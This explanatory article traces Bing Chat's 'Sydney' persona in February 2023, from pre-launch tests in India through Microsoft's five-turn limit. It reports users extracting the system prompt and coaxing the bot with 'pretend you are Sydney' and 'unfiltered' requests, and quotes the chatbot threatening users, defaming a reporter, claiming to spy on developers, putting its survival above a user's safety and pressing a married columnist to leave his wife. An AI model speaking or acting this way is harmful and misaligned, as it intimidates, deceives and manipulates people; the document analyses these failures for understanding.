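# Bing Chat's "Sydney" persona in February 2023: how the failure was found and whether it was corrected

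## What Bing Chat was and how it worked

Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, was a chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine, Bing, and opened to its first users on 7 February 2023. It answered questions in conversation, with links to web pages. It was mostly polite, but with some users it became hostile or professed love. O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, a report for the Associated Press, described a long exchange in which the chatbot compared the agency's reporter to Hitler and tied him to a murder in the 1990s. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a column for The New York Times, recounted a two-hour chat that ended with the chatbot declaring its love for him and advising him to leave his wife. In some of these replies, the chatbot called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it, and people have since used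 that name for the persona. The public learned of this behavior within days, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited every conversation to five exchanges.

### The launch of 7 February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, the day after Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft's partner OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, to enormous public interest. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Adds AI To Bing Search Engine, Edge Browser* presented the launch as a challenge to Google, and O'Brien wrote that Microsoft was racing to bring the technology to consumers before its rival. Microsoft (2023) gave a different reason in its launch post. It estimated that half of the ten billion search queries people type each day go unanswered, because people use search engines for things they weren't designed to do. Chat was meant for those harder requests,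 such as planning a trip or choosing a television.

Anyone could try a few sample queries on Bing's home page, but only people whom Microsoft had approved from a waiting list could use the chat, at first only on desktop computers. In its *Bing preview experience guide*, Microsoft told them to sign in through its Edge browser, expect some unexpected results, and report harmful ones with a feedback button or a flag icon. Members of the public in India had already used a prototype that Microsoft ran under the name Sydney.

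Microsoft opened Bing Chat to many people in what it called a "limited preview." After one week, the preview had testers in over 169 countries, according to Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge*. After two weeks, Microsoft had let in more than a million people, according to its post *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

### How the system made a reply

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, gives the most detailed account of how the system worked. Microsoft last updated it in April 2023, two months after the launch, and was changing the product daily, so some details may date from after Sydney. The general design, though, matches what Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, described in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* during the first weeks of the preview.

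At the launch, Microsoft suggested asking Bing Chat whether an Ikea Klippan loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. A component called the Bing Orchestrator turned such a question into search queries, perhaps one for the sofa's measurements and another for the car's load space, and ran them through Bing. It could do this several times for a single question. The searches were meant to give the model recent text from the web, since its training had stopped at an earlier date. Microsoft calls this *grounding*. It reduced errors, but the company conceded that replies could still contain statements the search results didn't support.

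The system then assembled the text that the model would work from. By Microsoft's description this had four parts:

- the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that Microsoft placed before every conversation and calls the *metaprompt*;
- the recent history of the conversation;
- the user's new message;
- the top search results.

Within days, users coaxed the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the hidden text behind every reply. BGR reported that Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the prompt was genuine. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, reproduces some of it. The first line describes Sydney, a name Microsoft did not want users to see, as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search. The next states that Sydney identifies as "Bing Search".

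The system prompt, or metaprompt, was written in ordinary English. Its rules strongly influenced which replies were likely, but did not guarantee that the model would follow them. Microsoft's glossary defines the metaprompt as "a program", which makes it sound more binding than it was, because a computer executes a program line by line.

All of this text went to the model, which wrote the reply. It was a *large language model*, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. For five weeks the public did not know for certain which one. Microsoft had said only that it came from OpenAI and was more powerful than ChatGPT, and O'Brien, who had interviewed Ribas, identified it as GPT-3.5. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing was running on a version of it customised for search, as Virtualization Review's *GPT-4,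 Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that anyone who had tried the preview in the past five weeks had used "an early version" of GPT-4. Those five weeks covered the whole period since the launch. Because the version was early, what OpenAI knew about the GPT-4 it released in March may not apply to the model Microsoft had put into Bing in February.

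(Microsoft also used the name Prometheus. In the launch post this meant its whole collection of techniques for joining OpenAI's model to Bing; Ribas called the combination an AI model in its own right. The words in a chat reply came from the GPT model either way.)

The last part was the output filter. Microsoft used *classifiers*, smaller models that sort text into categories, to check both what users typed and what the chatbot wrote. When a classifier flagged a reply, the system could withhold it, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search. When one of the two reporters, Roose, asked what the chatbot would do if it could take any action at all, it gave an answer about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, which an error message then replaced. The other, O'Brien, saw a toxic reply disappear within seconds, followed by a "fun fact" about the full name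 of a breakfast cereal mascot.

These episodes show that the filter acted after the model had written the text, so it could hide a reply but did nothing to make the model less likely to write another like it. The filter also depended on categories, and Microsoft's examples of problematic content include violence, self-harm, hateful speech and illegal activity. Declarations of love to a married columnist fit none of these very well, and those messages stayed on the screen.

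### Why the whole conversation shapes the next reply

If the owner of the Honda follows up with "And if I take the legs off?", the model can answer only because the system sends the earlier exchange along with the question. A language model of this kind does not learn from a conversation while it is going on, and it keeps no separate memory between replies. It generates each reply from the text it is given, and at the next message the system gives it a longer text that includes that reply.

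Microsoft calls one user message and its reply a *turn*. A *session* is a single conversation, after which the system clears the record. In a second post under the title *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said the context has to be cleared so that the model does not get confused. When O'Brien asked the chatbot to comment on its own insults, it replied that it did not recall any conversation with the Associated Press, as one would expect if his request had opened a new session.

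Within a session, everything said earlier, including the chatbot's own words, can affect later replies. Roose's newspaper published the transcript of his conversation, which contains an example. Early on he asked whether there were any rules the chatbot wished it could change. It said no, adding that the Bing team were very smart and that it trusted their decisions. He then asked what new ability it would like to have, and it said it would like to see images and videos. Some turns later he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the part of themselves that people keep hidden. The chatbot looked the term up (the reply begins with a reference to web search results), said it doubted it had one, and then suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wants to see images and wishes it could change its rules.

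Roose repeated both suggestions and asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". It wrote the passage that made the column famous only after that request, saying that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. In the same reply, it wrote that it wanted to see images and videos and to change its rules.

The chatbot had flatly denied wanting to change its rules only a short while before. As far as anyone knows, Microsoft had not altered the model or the system prompt in between, but the text the model was responding to had certainly changed. It now contained a theory of hidden desires, two possible desires and an explicit invitation to voice them, partly from Roose and partly from the chatbot itself. Each reply that went along with the theme then became part of the text the model used to produce the next. Microsoft noticed a milder form of this in the chatbot's first week, when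 it wrote that the model sometimes reflected users' tone.

Length alone did not determine whether a conversation went wrong. The system prompt remained in the model's input throughout and steered the model away from such failures, but it stayed the same length while the rest of the input grew. At launch, Microsoft had set no limit on the number of turns, and it reported that a few people had chatted for two hours.

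### Why a model can write as more than one character

The mechanism described so far explains why context matters. Explaining why a search product could play a lovesick character at all requires looking at how developers make a chatbot.

Chatbots like Bing Chat are built from a *base model*, a language model that has had only the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and to do that well it has to learn how all sorts of people write. Given the opening of a cookery column or a ransom note, it will probably continue the text in the same style. A base model is not an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web.

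*Fine-tuning* is further training, on a much smaller set of examples, that pushes the model towards one kind of text. For a chatbot, the examples are typically conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. Many developers then add *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare several replies to the same message and mark the ones they prefer. The developers train a second model to score replies by predicting those preferences, then repeatedly adjust the chatbot's model so that its replies score higher. After enough training, the model replies as a polite assistant by default. Whether the model in Bing had gone through RLHF before the launch is disputed.

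Even thorough training of this sort changes only how likely each character is, and the model can still write the others. Bing's model needed that ability because Microsoft advertised the chatbot as a writer of stories, poems and letters, and a model that writes stories has to be able to write villains. The essay in the AI Incident Database compares chatbots to actors in improvised comedy, whose first rule is to accept a partner's premise and build on it. On that view, the system prompt supplies one premise (a search assistant called Sydney) and the user can supply another. Roose wondered whether the model had drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human.

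The comparison to an actor is useful but has limits. An actor knows that the scene will end, whereas with a model there is no need to assume that a performer exists behind the part, or that the polite replies were hiding a real Sydney. The published conversations show that the system could produce this text and that certain conversations made it likely, but they cannot settle whether there was a performer or a real Sydney.

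### Detection, containment and correction

Microsoft argued that it needed public use to find problems like these. After the first week, it wrote that improving the product "can't be done solely in the lab." Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his would be "impossible to discover in the lab." Ribas wrote that two weeks with real users had taught his team more than several months of laboratory work. When the company announced the next version in May, Microsoft (2023) again called real-world testing critical. This general policy, which other AI developers share, is called *iterative deployment*. Developers release systems early and in steps, find the failures in use, and fix them.

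Bing Chat is a test of the claim that failures of released AI systems surface early and that the developers then correct them.

Whether the case supports that claim depends a good deal on what counts as correcting. *Detection* means that someone has observed the failure and reported it, whether or not the people in charge act on the report. Suppose a lift jams whenever it goes above the fifth floor, and a tenant who gets stuck leaves the caretaker a note about it. The failure has been detected even if the caretaker loses the note.

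The caretaker now reprograms the lift so that it serves only the first five floors. Nobody gets stuck any more, but tenants on the eighth floor can't take the lift home. This is *containment*, a measure that keeps users away from the failure and leaves its cause in place. It may be the right thing to do as an immediate response.

*Correction* means that an engineer finds the bent rail above the fifth floor and replaces it. A month without jams doesn't show that the rail was replaced, because a lift kept below the bend would not have jammed either. The test is whether the lift reaches the tenth floor when it is allowed to go there again.

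## Warnings before the launch, 2020 to January 2023

A user in India noticed Sydney's hostility on 23 November 2022, almost eleven weeks before the launch, and reported it on Microsoft's support forum. By then, Microsoft had been testing chatbots named Sydney in India for about two years. OpenAI reportedly also gave two warnings, one against a test of GPT-4 in India and one against rushing the model into Bing.

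Hardly anyone outside the two companies knew any of this on 7 February 2023. It came out in pieces over the next three years, and the evidence ranges from a dated forum post to the recollections of newspapers' unnamed sources.

### The first Sydney tests

Microsoft had been putting simple chatbots into Bing since 2017, according to Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (The Verge, 23 February 2023). The early ones were separate bots for individual websites. By 2021 Microsoft had moved to Sydney, a single bot that answered general questions. It looked much like the later Bing Chat, with a notice that the chat was experimental. Some users in India and China came across it in the first half of 2021, and late that year others noticed that it called itself Sydney.

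Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, told Warren that the company had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". A spokesperson was less precise with Bloomberg and Futurism, saying only that the tests had begun "more than a year ago", which is consistent with late 2020. The early date also has some independent support. When Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, wrote about the affair in his newsletter, a reader pointed him to a thread on Microsoft's forum in which someone was already discussing a Bing chatbot named Sydney in 2021.

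The chatbot's character in those years is less certain. People familiar with the early work told Warren anonymously that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Ribas called that model "game-changing". If Warren's sources are right, the chatbot's character changed within a few months of the new model's arrival.

### The complaint of 23 November 2022

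A user going by the name Deepa Gupta started the forum thread, titled "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed out that this was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few members of the public therefore had much experience of such chatbots.

Gupta said Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. It then wrote about a battle between its own creator and "Sophia", which Willison described as an obsession. Gupta warned that the conversation might end up in a report, and the chatbot replied that this was useless, that nobody would listen or care, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta delusional or paranoid.

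It also told a user who asked how to give feedback, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior." The first sentence was accurate in a narrow sense, but Microsoft could have learned from the feedback.

Daniel Rubino observed in Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* that Gupta became more aggressive as the exchange went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. Gupta's messages may have provoked some of Sydney's hostility, so the exchange is a poor guide to how Sydney treated polite users.

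Another exchange in the thread, dated 5 December 2022, is harder to blame on the user, who seems only to have corrected a factual error. According to Futurism, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, which he had bought in October, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation. Users had similar arguments with the chatbot in February 2023.

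Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, an article for the news site Semafor, quoted Microsoft's reply to the thread. A customer service representative wrote that she was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The press accounts of the thread mention no further reply from the company.

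The thread attracted no wider notice until 20 February 2023, thirteen days after the launch, when Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic, found it and posted a link on Mastodon. He thought Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia, and said the service representative had "no idea what's going on". A Twitter user shared the link. The next day Marcus told his readers that he had first thought the exchange was a hoax, because it seemed too embarrassing for Microsoft to be true, but had since concluded it was real.

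Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, wrote that the magazine Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others had received in February. Futurism gave the same warning about the transcripts in the thread.

The resemblance is strong evidence that the replies are genuine. Someone inventing them in November 2022 would have had to guess the peculiar style that made the chatbot notorious three months later. Microsoft has also confirmed that it was testing a chatbot called Sydney in India. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, the company neither confirmed nor disputed it, and referred the magazine to a blog post by Ribas about the new Bing. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives, according to a note Willison added in July 2025. Fully verifying the exchange would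 require Microsoft's logs of the conversation, if it kept them.

### What Microsoft said it had known

On 19 February 2023, the day before Schmidt found the thread, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reported that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

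On this account, Microsoft launched without knowing about the problem. But Bloomberg reported the same week that Microsoft had spent months tuning its chatbot models to fix aggressive or disturbing responses that dated back to November and that users had posted on the company's forum. If that is right, some people at Microsoft knew about the behavior before the launch and were still working on it when the product came out.

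The two accounts are not equally well supported, and neither is very strong. Bloomberg named no source for the months of tuning. The nearest support in its article is a spokesperson's statement that Microsoft continued to "tune our techniques", which is general enough to describe routine work at any software company. Bloomberg's reporters may have known more than they printed. Parakhin made his claim publicly and under his own name, but he had an obvious interest in it and had to retract part of it. The accounts could also both be true, since an engineer trying to make a model less rude might not have read the forum or told Parakhin about the work.

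Roulston told Warren that insights from the Indian tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing preview, but didn't say what they were. Her statement doesn't fit well with Parakhin's. If the team had studied the test results closely enough to learn from them, it's odd that it believed no one had complained. Matsakis objected that Microsoft had not at first disclosed that it had tested the chatbot in India, let alone what it had found there.

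Rubino concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behavior or negligent in releasing it. Matsakis thought executives could be excused for missing a few forum posts, but that they should have known chatbots tend to go wrong, especially when users provoke them. Microsoft had a particular reason to know this because Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016, soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it down in less than 24 hours. Scott, the chief technology officer, said on a podcast in February 2023 that Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems before it tried again.

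Microsoft did look for such failures. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit later in 2023, it described its red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI and Microsoft first red-teamed the model alone, and a team of experts then red-teamed Bing Chat itself over numerous rounds. Other testers used the chatbot without attacking it, to find failures that an innocent user might run into. Those testers were well placed to come across Sydney, but Microsoft did not report in the paper whether any of them had, or how long their conversations lasted.

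### The GPT-4 test and the safety board

Taken literally, Roulston's phrase "earlier models" describes what Microsoft started testing in late 2020. It may not describe the model Gupta had been talking to, because Microsoft had two years to change the model before Gupta complained. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tried GPT-4 on Bing in India, so it did change the model for at least some of the tests at some point in 2022.

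That test is controversial because of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies set up its review process in 2021, according to Microsoft's paper for the summit. The board had to review a model before its first release if the model reached a capability level the companies had agreed on. For each review, their teams documented the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. It wrote that GPT-4 had been through the joint process, but did not give a date for that review or mention India.

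Several news organizations have since reported that Microsoft ran the Indian test without the board's clearance. The Wall Street Journal did so in March 2025, in an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey. The excerpt was mainly about a different board, OpenAI's board of directors, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return within days. According to Windows Central's summary of the excerpt, an independent director learned about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

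*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt, adds that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that the safety board had approved only one. It is unclear whether any of the three related to Bing, but the directors evidently could not rely on Altman to tell them what the safety board had approved.

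The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described the internal memos the two reporters used, including material compiled by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* covered their reporting on India. Tasha McCauley was the director who had heard of the test informally. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft had gone ahead with the test, reportedly against OpenAI's advice.

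Madhyamam Online also reported that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, because someone there must have known what Microsoft was planning. Perhaps the staff who dealt with Microsoft knew and the directors did not. The published accounts don't say when Altman found out.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the company's tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, though the date of this reversal is unclear. The claim that GPT-4 was used there therefore no longer depends on anonymous sources.

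The claim that the safety board had not approved the model has weaker support. The confirmation, as Madhyamam Online reported it, concerned which model Microsoft had used, not whether the board had approved it. The public evidence on approval consists of the two investigations, which drew on interviews and internal documents that few outsiders have seen, and Hilton's remark, which comes from a named source.

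It's also uncertain how much a review would have helped. The board worked from documents the companies' own teams had prepared, and those teams might not have thought to test long, argumentative conversations. But a review would have told people outside the Bing team that the test was happening, and one of them might have asked what users in India were saying about it.

### OpenAI's warning about the launch

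The other warning concerned the launch itself. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft early that year. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarized the advice as a warning against putting the model into Bing without further training. The news agency IANS (2023) reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange responses might take time.

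If the report is accurate, OpenAI had roughly foreseen what went wrong. But "strange" is a broad term, and the reported warning does not show that anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to threaten users or declare its love for them, or had heard of the complaint from India.

There are reasons to be cautious about the report. It appeared four months after the failure, when people at OpenAI had good reason to remember having objected. It also described friction between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers. However, OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until March, which fits with a belief that the model needed more work in February, but also with an ordinary release schedule.

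Warren's unnamed sources said that Microsoft had planned to present the new Bing in late February, but moved the event up by a couple of weeks to counter Google's Bard. Keeping the original date would probably not have left enough time to retrain the model, though someone might have used the extra two weeks to search the support forum for "Sidney".

### Which model wrote the replies, and who read the complaint

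Nobody outside Microsoft can say for certain which model Gupta was talking to, but an early version of GPT-4 seems most likely. Microsoft had access to the new model by the summer of 2022 and tested it in India that year, and Warren's sources said Sydney's personality changed in late 2022. The replies Gupta received also closely resemble those an early GPT-4 produced in February 2023.

The evidence is circumstantial, though. Bloomberg called the Sydney that drew the complaints an older model, and Microsoft may have given GPT-4 to only some of the users in India while the rest kept using its predecessor. But the phrase "earlier models" could also describe an early build of GPT-4 that preceded the one Microsoft launched.

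How serious a warning the complaint was depends on which model Gupta was using. If it was GPT-4, the complaint on Microsoft's forum described the failure in nearly the same system that the company was about to release to the public. If it was an older model, an engineer who read the thread could reasonably have hoped that the replacement would behave better.

It isn't clear that any engineer read the complaint. The only Microsoft employee known to have seen it before the launch is the customer service representative, who could not tell whether it was about Bing. Parakhin did not explain how his team missed it or say whether the team's analysis included the support forum. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft spent months tuning its models against such replies. If so, the people who ordered that work must have known about the behavior, but neither they nor Microsoft have said publicly whether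 they learned of it from Gupta.

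## How users and journalists found the behaviour, 7 to 17 February 2023

Within a week of the launch, users were encountering the same hostility that Gupta had reported from India in November. This time they posted the conversations on Reddit and Twitter, and reporters noticed. Users found the system prompt first, and several of the worst later conversations were about that leak and the people responsible for it.

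| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft opens Bing Chat to its first users |
| 8 February | Kevin Liu obtains the system prompt |
| 9 February | Marvin von Hagen obtains it too |
| 12 February | A Reddit user asks where a film is showing and gets into a quarrel about the year |
| 13 February | Another Reddit user reports that the chatbot turns hostile when it reads articles about the leak |
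| 14 February | Ars Technica reproduces the hostility; Microsoft confirms the prompt to The Verge; von Hagen posts a threat against him; Kevin Roose has his two-hour conversation in the evening |
| 15 February | The chatbot ties an Associated Press reporter to a murder and tells The Verge that it spied on Microsoft's staff; Ben Thompson writes up his sessions at about this time |
| 16 February | Roose publishes his column and transcript; Seth Lazar posts a threat against him |
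| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of conversations |

### The leak and the articles about it

Liu, a student at Stanford, obtained the prompt the day after the launch, and Willison (2023) quoted some of its rules on his blog on 9 February. Von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained it that same day. One copy would have proved little, because a language model can easily invent a document, but Willison pointed out in *Bing* (2023), a blog post of 15 February, that several people using different approaches had obtained effectively the same text. Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge a day earlier that the prompt was genuine. According to BGR, Microsoft described Sydney as the code name of a chat experience it had worked on before the current one.

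The leak put Liu's and von Hagen's names on the web, along with news stories about what they had done, and Bing Chat searched the web before answering. The technology site Ars Technica had run one of those stories on 10 February, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). After the Reddit user's report of 13 February, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards tried the experiment with the site's own article. According to Tech Newsday's *Bing Chat AI gives irrelevant replies to ArsTechnica Article* (2023), the chatbot called the article inaccurate, accused the site of a history of misinformation and sensationalism, and told the user to stop believing it.

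The chatbot had another outburst when asked about the second article, Edwards's write-up of the experiment. It called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy", Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*.

### The quarrel about the year

The Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing, and explained that this meant the recent sequel. Bing Chat replied that the film was not showing yet because it would come out on 16 December 2022. It also correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot apologized for its mistake and wrongly said that the year was 2022.

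Willison reproduced only the highlights, so the real message counts may be somewhat higher than those given here. At the sixth message the chatbot was still friendly, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. At about the eighth it wrote, "You are wasting my time and yours." At the tenth it called the user wrong, confused and rude, and said it had been "a good Bing". By the twelfth it was demanding that the user apologize, drop the argument or start again "with a better attitude".

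The system prompt instructed the chatbot to follow every reply with suggestions for the user's next message, which Bing displayed as buttons. One suggestion under the ultimatum was for the user to admit being wrong and apologize.

Willison first thought the screenshots looked like a prank, but decided they were probably genuine because they fit the other examples then appearing and the user's comment history looked like that of an ordinary Reddit user. The first reason is a bit circular, since the other examples were mostly screenshots too. Marcus Hutchins, a British cybersecurity researcher, provided stronger evidence. He had also doubted the exchange, so he asked Bing Chat about *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever* and got a similar argument, The Daily Wire reported.

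This case deserves more weight than some more lurid ones because the user asked a search engine a normal question and, though stubborn, was polite and right.

Another Reddit user, yaosio, unintentionally prompted distressed replies by asking the chatbot whether it remembered their previous session. It said it did and produced a blank box. When yaosio remarked that the box was empty, at the third message in the screenshots, it replied with repeated pleas for help remembering. Asked how this felt, it wrote that it was "sad and scared", and after one more message it asked why it had to be Bing Search. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, put the "sad and scared" line in a Fortune headline on 14 February, a week after the launch, when the problem was already national news.

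### Threats and confessions

Von Hagen received his threat in reply to a single message, in which he introduced himself, asked what the chatbot knew and honestly thought of him, and asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The system ran two searches and found his tweet about the leaked rules. It called him a curious and intelligent person and a potential threat, and said that its rules were more important than not harming him. It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first" but would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, then thanked him for using Bing Chat and ended with a smiley.

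Von Hagen's question was leading, since it asked whether his own safety or the rules mattered more. He hadn't asked for a threat to call the police, though.

Much of the reply to von Hagen comes from the system prompt, which told Sydney to respond to requests for harmful content by adding a disclaimer, summarizing search results harmlessly, or doing a similar but harmless task. The reply lists the same options in nearly the same words, directly after the line about harming him first. That line looks like a mangled version of a safety rule. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware got a similar sentence when he asked the chatbot about its critics. According to Futurism, it spoke of suing them, and of harming them in retaliation, but only "if they harm me first or request harmful content".

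Press accounts word the chatbot's threat to von Hagen differently. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes the chatbot calling him "a threat to my security and privacy", while the version Willison copied refers to its "integrity and safety". In *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, Tangermann quoted another line, in which the chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival over his. Von Hagen most likely asked more than once and got a different reply each time.

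Lazar, a philosophy professor, tweeted on 16 February that Sydney had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose. Sydney told him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. My Modern Met reproduced the tweet.

When a reporter from The Verge asked Bing Chat for inside gossip about Microsoft, it claimed to have taken control of its developers' webcams and watched them without their knowledge, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of similar cases. The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) included this exchange alongside examples that users had shared on Reddit and Twitter. The chatbot also told Nathan Edwards, a reviews editor at The Verge, that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with the developer and then committed murder.

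Bing Chat almost certainly couldn't operate a webcam, as Axios noted in *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023), and according to its system prompt, its actions were limited to the chat box. The reporter had asked for juicy gossip, so the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of hostility, but it does show how readily the system made up a crime to satisfy such a request.

### The Associated Press reporter

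In a less playful conversation on 15 February, O'Brien asked the chatbot about mistakes it had made, and it complained about the Associated Press's coverage of them. Allyn (2023) added in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, that the insults started only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down.

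NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, which carried the agency's report, describes a long conversation in which the chatbot denied the errors and threatened to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods. It became more hostile each time he asked it to explain itself. Late in the conversation, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence connecting him with a murder in the 1990s.

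O'Brien had provoked the chatbot, but he had also tested it as reporters test any product that gives wrong answers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that a chatbot that defames people and leaves them deeply disturbed has a far more serious problem than its tone.

### Ben Thompson's attempts to bring Sydney out

Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, at first couldn't get Bing Chat to respond as Sydney. He tried copying messages from other people's screenshots, but wrote that this "never seems to work". He suspected that Microsoft was updating the system. Chance may also explain his failures, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

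After earlier attempts had failed, Thompson asked the chatbot about von Hagen. For four messages it stayed calm, describing von Hagen as friendly and saying it would report any harm to its developers because revenge was against its rules. In the fifth message Thompson asked how it would take revenge if it had no rules, and it refused to answer. In the sixth he told it to pretend that it was Sydney and that the rules did not apply. The chatbot then wrote several paragraphs on how it might get back at von Hagen, but they disappeared before Thompson could take a screenshot.

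Thompson sent six more messages to try to get the text back. He flattered the chatbot, appealed to research and announced a new rule that it could not disagree with him. It kept refusing, mostly politely. Its sharpest reply came at the twelfth message, when he complained that it was a bad assistant and it asked why he was a bad researcher.

In later sessions totalling about two hours, Thompson sympathized with Sydney and had it invent an AI that was its opposite. Sydney called this character Venom and described how Venom might take revenge on Liu. Near the end, Thompson called Sydney a girl and refused to apologize. The chatbot told him he was not a good person and said it would block and report him.

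Thompson also noticed that the chatbot tended to lose the character and go back to being Bing whenever it ran a search. A user looking for information would have had no reason to notice this, but Thompson found it annoying and worked around it. With von Hagen, a search had had the opposite effect, because it turned up his own tweet about the chatbot's rules.

### Kevin Roose's two hours

Roose also went looking for Sydney. He told The Ringer (2023) in a podcast interview that he had started after seeing screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits. He talked to it for two hours on 14 February, and the transcript ran to about 10,000 words.

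Fortune (2023) reports that Roose began with mild questions about images, then asked about stress and inappropriate requests, and only then about the shadow self. When he explicitly asked for an unfiltered answer, the chatbot also described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and a wish to become human.

According to a second article in Fortune (2023), the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, a secret it claimed to have told nobody else. Roughly halfway through the conversation, it then wrote that it wanted to be with him and was in love with him because he was the first person to listen to it.

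Roose wrote in his column, which the Irish Times reprinted as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere". This somewhat understates his own part. He had already spent about an hour asking the chatbot about its feelings and hidden wishes, and a confession of love is a fairly ordinary development in a story of that kind. McGregor (2023) reads the whole transcript this way in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, an essay that compares chatbots to improvising actors. Still, Roose's questions about hidden wishes were very different from asking the chatbot to fall in love with him.

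The chatbot's next replies are much harder to attribute to Roose. When he told it that he was happily married, it replied that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's dinner. He wrote that it kept returning to the subject for much of the next hour, despite his attempts to deflect it (quoted in Mind Matters, *Love at First Click?*, 2023).

At one point he asked for help buying a rake. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), the written version of Allyn's report, the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider when choosing one, and then wrote that it just wanted to love him and be loved by him.

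The question about the rake is the transcript's best test of whether changing the subject could bring Bing back. Practical questions usually turned Thompson's Sydney back into Bing, but here the effect lasted for only one list. By then the conversation contained so much romance that changing the subject no longer got rid of it. A user who had reached the same point by accident would have had no obvious way out except to start a new session.

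### Whether it took a long conversation

Microsoft soon suggested that the trouble came in extended sessions of 15 or more questions. The published cases allow a rough check.

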